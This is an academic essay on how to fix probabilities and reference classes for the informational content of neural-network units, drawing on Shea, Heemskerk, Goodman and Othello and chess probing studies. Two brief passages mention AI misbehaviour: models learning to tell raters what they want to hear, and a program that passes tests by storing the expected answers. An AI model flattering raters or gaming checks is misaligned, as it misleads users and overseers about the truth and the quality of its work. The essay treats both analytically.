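Shea also ties the class to the history of the system, but begins by asking why a correlation holds. In one of Shea's examples, a shade of green appears on meat when harmful bacteria are growing, and the same shade on a leaf happens to indicate a plant toxin. Someone who learned from bad meat to avoid green food would be right about the leaf, but only by luck, because the two correlations have different explanations. Shea therefore requires that the signal raise the probability of the condition it carries information about throughout a region, or lower it throughout, for a single reason.

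This removes some gerrymandered classes but not all of them. A region made up of meat and leaves fails the test. A region shaped like a star of David in northern waters passes, because the magnetic field gives the same reason everywhere inside it, which is also why its odd shape does no harm. Many overlapping regions will pass, and Shea doesn't try to find a unique one. Which region matters depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why a system came to respond to a signal as it does, we should look at the region in which evolution, learning or a similar process stabilised that response. If we ask whether the response will succeed in future, we should look at the region where the system will operate.

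For the model with a door camera, this gives 0.11 for the second question. The first question has several answers, since each stage of training may have stabilised a different response to the same unit. In pretraining, the later layers may have come to use the firing to predict the word "dog" in a caption, because it correlated with dogs in web pictures. In reinforcement learning, they may have come to use it in recommending a visit to the vet, because it correlated with dogs in the simulated conversations. This seems better than pooling. But it means the firing of one unit can have two reference classes at once, so we have to separate the responses before we can count anything.

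It is also unclear how finely to divide the stages. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a response that pretraining created, in which case both classes contributed. Shea says the correlation must be strong enough to explain the stabilisation, and that the strength required depends on the facts of the case. We could in principle investigate those facts for a network by retraining it without the clinic photographs and checking whether the response still appears.

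### The capacity we want to explain

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, also appeals to functions, but not to history. Heemskerk argues that cognitive neuroscience implicitly takes a representation's content to be the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. Almost anything could be a candidate, so Heemskerk uses functions to narrow the range to items that could help explain a capacity, such as recognising faces. One of Heemskerk's toy examples uses the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth.

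Heemskerk prefers functions in the sense described by the philosopher Robert Cummins. A part's Cummins function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, however the part came about. The heart of a creature that came together by accident this morning would still have the function of pumping blood. This is convenient for networks because if we copy the weights into another machine, the copy has the same capacities as the original, and we don't need to decide whether the original's history counts as its own.

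A capacity usually determines what kind of inputs to consider, but not how common each kind is. This matters a lot for a theory that looks for the *most* mutual information. Suppose 10% of the pictures show dogs, 10% show foxes, and the unit fires for 90% of the dogs and 5% of the pictures with neither. By day, it fires for 5% of the foxes, so it carries 0.27 bits about whether there is a dog and 0.14 bits about whether there is a dog or a fox. At dusk, when foxes are harder to tell apart from dogs, it fires for 80% of the foxes, so it carries 0.18 bits about dogs and 0.39 bits about dogs or foxes. On Heemskerk's theory, if these are the only two candidates, the unit represents dogs by day and dogs-or-foxes at dusk. The capacity to recognise animals doesn't determine whether to count the day pictures, the dusk pictures or both.

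We could make the capacity more specific, such as "recognising dogs in web pictures" for the pretrained model and "recognising dogs at this door tonight" for the customer's model. Each specific capacity gives a reference class, so multi-stage training poses no special problem. But the finished model has all of these capacities, and which one we study depends on our interests. That is acceptable if we only want a good explanation, but less so for someone like Dretske, who wanted the information to exist before anyone asked for an explanation.

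### Homogeneous classes

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Wesley Salmon instead required the class to be *homogeneous*, meaning that dividing it further never changes the probability. If the dog detector is more reliable by day than at night, the class "pictures that make the unit fire" isn't homogeneous, and we should divide it. The ideal class is the broadest homogeneous one.

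For a model trained in stages, P(dog | fires) differs between the web pictures and the clinic pictures, so the pooled class isn't homogeneous and this rule forbids pooling. The stages won't be homogeneous either. As long as the picture settles whether it shows a dog, we can keep dividing by features of the picture until each class contains only dogs or no dogs. Every probability is then 0 or 1, which is the triviality result again. Homogeneous classes can have intermediate probabilities only for conditions that the picture doesn't settle, such as whether the dog was hungry.

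We might allow only some divisions, such as those that depend on the unit and a few simple facts like the time of day. That makes the probabilities useful again, but someone has to choose which divisions to allow. Roth and Tolbert add that nobody could verify from finite data that a class is homogeneous, because the unrestricted requirement covers every possible division. There are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to divide the detector's 135 firings into two groups, and many of them will separate dogs from other animals by chance.

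### Many classes at once

Roth and Tolbert check many classes instead of looking for the right one. They call a model's probabilities *consistent* with a class if the average prediction for its members matches the proportion of positive outcomes among them, within some tolerance. *Multicalibration*, a method from research on algorithmic fairness, requires consistency with all the classes in a large collection. The collection contains only classes that can be picked out with a limited amount of computation and data, so people can check the requirement in practice.

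They admit that this doesn't determine a probability for Alfred, but they claim that two equally well-supported models can't keep disagreeing substantially about many cases. Suppose 80 of the dog detector's 135 firings happen by day, 72 of them with a dog, and 55 happen at night, 18 of them with a dog. Analyst A assigns 0.67 to every firing, while analyst B assigns 0.9 by day and 0.33 at night. Both are consistent with the class of all firings, since 90 of the 135 occur with a dog. But the firings on which the analysts disagree form new classes to check, and when there are many cases, the check shows which estimate to revise. A expects about 37 dogs in the 55 night-time firings, but there are only 18, so A must revise the estimate.

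This is progress on the problem within a population. But Roth and Tolbert start by fixing a set of cases and a distribution over them, and test the models on samples from that distribution. An analyst who is well calibrated for the pretraining pictures and one who is well calibrated for the door cameras are making predictions about different populations, so their disagreement can't show that either is wrong. For a model trained in stages, the method can refine the estimate for each stage but doesn't determine which stage fixes what the unit indicates.

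A more modest option is to drop the single number and ask what holds in every class we care about. For the dog detector, the probability of a dog when it fires ranges from 0.11 to 0.96, but firing raises the probability of a dog in all three classes. That stability might be enough for theories that define information as raising a probability.

Even this depends on how we group the classes. Suppose a different unit rarely fires for clinic photographs but often fires at the front door, perhaps because headlights set it off. In 1,000 clinic pictures, 600 show dogs, and the unit fires for 60 of those and 20 of the rest, so a firing raises the probability of a dog from 0.6 to 0.75. In 1,000 door pictures, 20 show dogs, and the unit fires for 16 of those and 490 of the rest, so a firing raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03. In the combined collection, 31% of the pictures show dogs, but only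 76 of the 586 firings, or 13%, come with one. A firing makes a dog more probable in each collection but less probable in the two combined, which is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. To say that the unit carries positive information about dogs, we must therefore decide whether the clinic and the door are two classes or one.

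## Can frequencies in training data be law-like?

If we take the probabilities from the training data, they are proportions in one collection of pictures or texts, which may be the wrong kind of fact for a theory of content. An activation type that is about dogs should still be about dogs in pictures outside that collection, such as one the network receives tomorrow or one it would have received if the camera had pointed the other way.

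We can put the worry as an argument:

1. Informational theories of content need regularities that hold in unobserved cases and in cases that never occur.
2. Frequencies in training data describe one finite collection of examples.
3. Facts about one finite collection don't settle what would happen outside it.

If all of this is true, training frequencies can't supply the regularities that informational theories need.

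The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1947 discussed the coins in his pocket. Suppose they were all silver. "All the coins in Goodman's pocket are silver" would then have no exceptions, just like the law that copper conducts electricity. But a copper coin would not have turned into silver if Goodman had pocketed it, whereas a copper coin that was never minted would have conducted electricity if it had existed.

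Training data can be like the pocket. Perhaps one photographer took the dog detector's 1,000 pictures, and every dog they met wore a collar and no cat did. P(dog | collar) is then 1 in the data, but the first cat with a collar would break the regularity.

### Accidents that carry information

Scarantino denies that information requires law-like correlations. Suppose someone knows that all the coins in Goodman's pocket are silver. If they learn that a particular coin is in the pocket, they can be certain that it is silver. If one in five coins is silver in general, the news carries log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits. Scarantino accepts that such correlations support no counterfactuals and that nobody can count on them to continue. In Scarantino's view, this makes them unreliable carriers of information, and philosophers who exclude them confuse what information is with the question of when a signal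 transmits it reliably.

This defends the claim that a unit carries information about dogs relative to the training pictures. It gives less support to a theory of content, because Scarantino adds in a footnote that representation, unlike information, may require a non-accidental connection. Scarantino thinks only reliable information is likely to give rise to representations.

Stegmann takes accidents seriously for a different reason, that they can explain how an animal came to behave as it does. In experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, rats heard a tone and sometimes received a shock. When the probability of a shock was 0.4 with the tone and 0 without it, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. With 0.2 and 0 they learned it almost as well. With 0.2 in both cases they hardly learned it at all, although the tone came with a shock just as often as before. The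 proportions in those trials explain the difference in learning, whatever produced them. Stegmann also mentions rats that learned to avoid a food after X-rays had made them ill, though the food had nothing to do with the illness.

The point applies even more directly to networks. Each training step changes the weights by an amount that depends only on the current weights and the examples in that step. Two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same pictures in the same order will end with the same weights (apart from rounding), whether the collars were a coincidence or the result of a by-law that makes dog owners buy them. Pictures outside the training data have no effect on the weights, so the frequencies in the data are enough to explain why a network responds to collars.

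Underlying mechanisms do matter when we ask why the response keeps working. Stegmann grants that without one, we would arguably have no justification for predicting that a correlation will continue. Millikan, whom Stegmann quotes, similarly holds that a prediction based on an old sample is right for a reason only if something explains why the correlation persists in the new one.

### A reason for the correlation to persist

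Millikan's 2000 definition of natural signs includes this requirement. Natural signs belong to types that correlate with what they signify, and there must be a reason, "grounded in natural necessity", why the correlation extends through a period of time or from one place to another. The sign need not cause what it signifies or result from it. Magnetic north doesn't cause low oxygen, but in northern waters the two stay aligned, so Millikan's bacterium can rely on the connection.

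Shea made the idea more precise in 2007. A signal type R carries the correlational information that a condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time,

chance(C | R) > chance(C | not R).

This requires much less than a law of nature. The chance can be well below 1, and the region can be small. If a town's by-law requires dogs to wear collars, then a collar raises the chance of a dog for the same reason throughout that town, even if the next town has no such by-law.

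The condition also answers the argument above. A training set is finite, but a stable process can produce a finite collection. The lamp-post camera's pictures from March, for example, are evidence about April too. Similarly, if Goodman had reserved his pocket for silver coins, we could reasonably say that one more coin in it would also have been silver. The original generalisation was accidental because nothing explained it, not because there were few coins.

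But then the law-like thing is the process that produced the data, and the frequency is evidence for it. Shea's condition refers to chances and explicitly doesn't identify them with frequencies. Scarantino points out that Shea leaves the interpretation of these chances as a "topic for another day". So we can't tell from a training set alone which of its frequencies have a reason behind them, and we have to look at where the data came from.

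### The rules of a game

Board games are a good place to start because we know exactly which rules the data follow. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the Othello-playing model that Chalmers discusses in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games made of random legal moves, giving it only lists of squares, with no board and no rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they left out of the training set all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose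 only to 0.02%. The sequences of moves in the test games were new, though some of the boards probably were not, because different openings can lead to the same board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this result to rule out that the model just recalls games from its training.

The probes support this reading. A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the activations of the best layer, got the state of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that simpler, linear probes also work, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recovered the board from seven different language models with up to 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues also edited the activations so that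 their probe classified a disc as the other colour, and found that such edits could control the model's predictions.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) notes that the edited board may be one that no legal game can reach. Such a board has a frequency of zero in the training data and would have a frequency of zero in any larger collection of legal games, yet the rules still determine which moves would be legal on it. This is a very clear case of a regularity that extends beyond the frequencies it produced.

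The rules determine which moves are legal, but the generator that made the games determines how often each one occurs. This generator picks each legal move with equal probability, though its programmers could have chosen differently, so if there are eight legal moves, the ideal prediction gives each 1/8. But some probabilities are the same however players choose among the legal moves. If an activation type occurs only when a certain square holds a black disc, then P(black | activation) is 1 in any collection of legal games where the activation occurs. For a state that tracks the board perfectly, the rules could therefore give Dretske's probability of 1 without an input distribution. A state that a probe can read with 1.7% errors comes close to perfect tracking.

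Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 games from human championships. The rules were the same, but the model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. There were far fewer games, and their moves reflect strategy as well as the rules, because good players avoid bad moves. A bad but legal move can be as rare in these games as an illegal one, so a model that learns only from which moves occur can't easily tell them apart.

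Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, separated the two regularities by replacing 10% of the moves with random legal ones. The model trained on random games still completed 97% of its games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed 5%. Vafa and colleagues also show by example that a high score can mean little. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 carries no information about the board. Its prediction is still legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

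Even the model trained on random games doesn't follow the rules exactly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the probability that it would play an illegal move if it drew its moves from its own output. This probability grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at the 58th move. Although the rules are exact, the regularity that connects this model's states to the board has exceptions, which we can only find by testing the model.

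### Optics, habits and conventions

Most training data don't come from one set of rules. For example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn reflects several regularities that hold for different reasons.

Some frequencies in training data follow from optics. A dog twice as far from the camera takes up about half the width in the picture, and its shadow falls on the side away from the sun. These regularities also hold for photographs that nobody took. Others depend on people. Dogs often appear on grass because owners take them to parks, and they often face the camera because owners call them. People's habits are fairly stable, so these regularities would probably also hold in next year's pictures, but they would not hold in pictures from a veterinary operating theatre. The dog detector's forward probability of 0.9 depends on both kinds of regularity, because it depends on how fur reflects light and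 on how many of the dogs were photographed at night.

Linguistic conventions fall between laws of nature and accidental patterns. No law of nature requires English speakers to write "the dog barks" but "the dogs bark". But speakers learn the pattern from one another and want others to understand them, so it extends to sentences that nobody has written yet. If a language model has a unit that fires for plural subjects, its firing raises the chance of a verb without an "s" throughout the community of standard English writers, for a single reason. That satisfies Shea's condition, but it wouldn't satisfy a philosopher who wanted a law that holds everywhere and always, since the pattern is weaker in some dialects and could disappear in a few centuries.

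### Shortcuts

Some regularities in training data have a good explanation but are still not useful. Machine-learning researchers call them *shortcuts* when a network relies on them. A standard example is a mark on an X-ray that shows which hospital took it.

Suppose we train a network to recognise pneumonia on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. The first specialises in lung disease, and 400 of its X-rays show pneumonia. The second is a general hospital, and 50 of its X-rays do. Technicians at the first hospital put a small metal letter in the corner of each X-ray, and one unit in the network fires for that letter. In the pooled data, 22.5% of the X-rays show pneumonia. The rate is 40% for those with the letter and 5% for those without it, so the unit carries 0.14 bits of information about pneumonia.

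Unlike the coin case, this correlation is not accidental. The first hospital will keep treating lung patients and its technicians will keep using the letter, so the correlation has a reason to persist, as Millikan and the later Dretske required. The letter also meets Shea's condition within the region made up of the two hospitals, yet hardly anyone would call the unit a pneumonia detector.

The letter doesn't depend on the disease in the right way. If one of the 400 patients had been healthy and had come to the same hospital for a check-up, the letter would still have been on the X-ray, but a white patch on the lung, which pneumonia causes, would have been absent. Cohen and Meskin's counterfactual definition therefore gives the natural result that the letter carries no information about the disease, while theories that require only a stable rise in probability don't.

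Shea's later theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires only a bare correlation, P(C | R) > P(C), and uses other factors to narrow down the content. The main one is what caused the system's behaviour to become stable. Frogs keep snapping at flies because flies feed them, not because flies are small and black. Similarly, the network's answers led to smaller corrections during training when the patient did have pneumonia (or at least was labelled as having it). The X-ray's coming from the first hospital helped only because it made pneumonia more likely. On this approach, the network's answer would be about pneumonia, while the unit would be about the hospital, because the unit's correlation with the hospital would explain why the answer correlates with the disease. These contents are sensible, but the approach doesn't make the correlation any more likely to hold at a third hospital.

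Training can even favour the shortcut over the better sign. Stegmann describes an effect in animal learning called *blocking*. If rats first learn that a noise predicts a shock and then receive the noise and a light together before each shock, they don't learn to expect a shock from the light alone, although the light also raises the probability of a shock. Something similar can happen in a classifier, because the usual training method changes the weights in proportion to the error in the answer. If the network already predicted every diagnosis perfectly from a mark, the error would be zero and the network would learn nothing about lungs from further training.

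A regularity can hold without exception in training data only because of how people prepared the data. For example, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games after removing every game longer than 150 moves. The rules of chess don't change at that length, but many of the models, especially some of those trained on the most data, suddenly became extremely unreliable once a game went past the lengths in the training set.

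### Comparing environments

One way to find shortcuts is to collect data in several environments and check which relations hold in all of them. In our example, the letter raises the probability of pneumonia when we pool the two hospitals' data, but not within either hospital, because every X-ray from the first has the letter and none from the second does.

The result depends on which relation we compare, though. Suppose that in both hospitals a white patch shows up in 80% of the X-rays with pneumonia and in 10% of the others. These forward probabilities are the same in both hospitals, but the inverse probability, that of pneumonia given a patch, is 0.84 in the first (320 of 380 X-rays with a patch) and 0.30 in the second (40 of 135). If we kept only signs with the same inverse probability everywhere, we would throw out the patch along with the letter. If we require only that the sign raise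 the probability of pneumonia in each hospital, as Shea's condition suggests, the patch passes, since it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.84 in the first and from 0.05 to 0.30 in the second.

Only the tendency of pneumonia to produce patches has a chance of being law-like here. The inverse probability, that a patient with patches has pneumonia, also depends on which patients a hospital admits.

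Balogh and Jelasity's main experiment also compares environments. On ordinary test games, their models trained on the largest data sets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. An adversary then played against them, always choosing the legal move after which the model was most likely to reply illegally. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, the adversary forced an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with an opening from the training set and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. The rules are the same in both environments and only the way of reaching the position differs, so much of what the model had learned must have depended on how people usually play.

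Comparing environments can expose a shortcut but can't rule one out. If every hospital in the study uses the same brand of scanner, a regularity that depends on the scanner will look stable. We also have to decide what counts as a separate environment, which is the reference-class problem again.

### Models that learn from text

A language model trained only on text is one step further from the world. Someone sees a dog and writes about it, the writing becomes training data, and the model's activations depend on the writing. The connection between the dog and the activations therefore also depends on whether people observe correctly, write honestly and use words in the usual way.

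This added link between the world and texts exists partly because people often write about what is there and want to be understood. But it can also preserve mistakes. Many people have written that Napoleon was short, although he was about average height for his time. The frequency with which "short" appears with "Napoleon" is a stable fact about texts that can be explained, but it is better evidence of what people believe than of his height.

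Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text-trained models can have states that refer to things in the world. On their view, a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and has a history of selection in which carrying that information helped it survive. The second condition makes error possible. Neurons that evolution selected for detecting edges make a mistake when they fire without an edge, but smoke without fire is not a mistake, because smoke was not selected for indicating fire.

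They think text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. As evidence they cite work showing that language models' representations of cities predict the cities' coordinates better than chance, and that larger models do this better. They also offer a thought experiment in which a device records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network is trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have very rich data, but it would still have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. Text has the same limitation and contains less information, so the difference between the two is one of degree.

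For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning that rewards helpful and accurate answers. In a later summary, they explain that an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is, so this training keeps the internal states that carry information about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting the next word can be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move.

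If this is right, it weakens the first claim in the argument we started with. A theory that relies on selection needs the correlation to hold only where the selection took place, not in every counterfactual case. If training kept a state because it indicated dogs, then a fox that activates it tomorrow causes an error but doesn't change the state's content. Frequencies in the training data may therefore be enough, provided that carrying information is what training rewarded.

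It is not obvious that fine-tuning selected for truth. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also conclude that training meets the selection condition, but they start from the worry that language models learn to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear, with no direct pressure towards truth. If raters who mistakenly believe that Napoleon was short reward the answer "short", then training favours states that indicate the raters' opinions. Where raters check answers against reliable sources, their opinions match the facts. The argument from fine-tuning therefore depends on how well raters check answers, which we would have to assess topic by topic.

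The suggestion about board games also has mixed support. Li and colleagues found that the board representation affects the Othello model's predictions. But Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess models, the board positions that probes recover play no causal role in predicting the next move. A state can't have survived because of information that made no difference to the predictions.

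Others object that selection of this kind doesn't produce content at all. In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep machines running at a steady setting, and asked how the two cases differ. Anyone who finds it absurd that such a controller represents something will need a further condition. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) proposes that the difference between correct and incorrect must matter within the system's own organisation, and not only to an outside observer. Wu distinguishes states that meet this condition from *statistical encodings*, which compress regularities in the training data, and doubts that existing theories can explain how a system gets from statistical encodings to such states without assuming what they set out to explain. This objection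 applies whether or not the frequencies are law-like, because even a training set that followed exact laws would at first produce statistical encodings.

### Simulators and machine-checked tasks

If the problem with training data is that we don't know which regularities underlie them, we could generate the data from known rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. They drew masses, positions and velocities at random, aiming for orbits like those of known planets around other stars, and calculated each planet's path with Newton's laws. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny next to the star's. A transformer trained on these paths predicted orbits well, even in planetary systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. The forces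 it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of planetary systems.

Every path in the data obeyed the same exact law, which holds for any planet one could simulate. So the frequencies were as law-like as frequencies can be, apart from the choice of starting conditions. But the network apparently learned from them a collection of rules of thumb that work for predicting paths. A good simulator therefore guarantees a law-like connection between the world it simulates and the network's input, though each type of activation still needs to be tested separately.

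Giving the network the rule directly doesn't solve this either. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess models on all the legal moves at each step, instead of only the move played in the game. The adversary still forced an illegal move in more than 99% of games against the three models trained this way on random games with no additional training objective.

Machine-checked tasks apply the rule at a different point. In reinforcement learning with a proof checker, for example, the model writes a mathematical proof and receives a reward only if a program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. The checker applies the same standard to proofs that nobody has written yet, and the model can't earn reward by flattering a human rater. This removes the weakest part of the argument from fine-tuning, since training now rewards correctness itself (bugs in the checker aside). People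 still choose the problems, so how often each kind appears in training depends on their choices.

Many automatic checks are less exact than this. Programmers often test code on examples, so if a model has to write a program that sorts lists, they might run it on twenty lists and check the results. A program that only stored the twenty right answers would pass. "Every list in the test comes out sorted" would then be true in the same way as "every coin in Goodman's pocket is silver", and the program would fail on a twenty-first list. A proof checker doesn't rely on examples, but it can only check the statement that somebody typed in, which may not express the theorem they had in mind.
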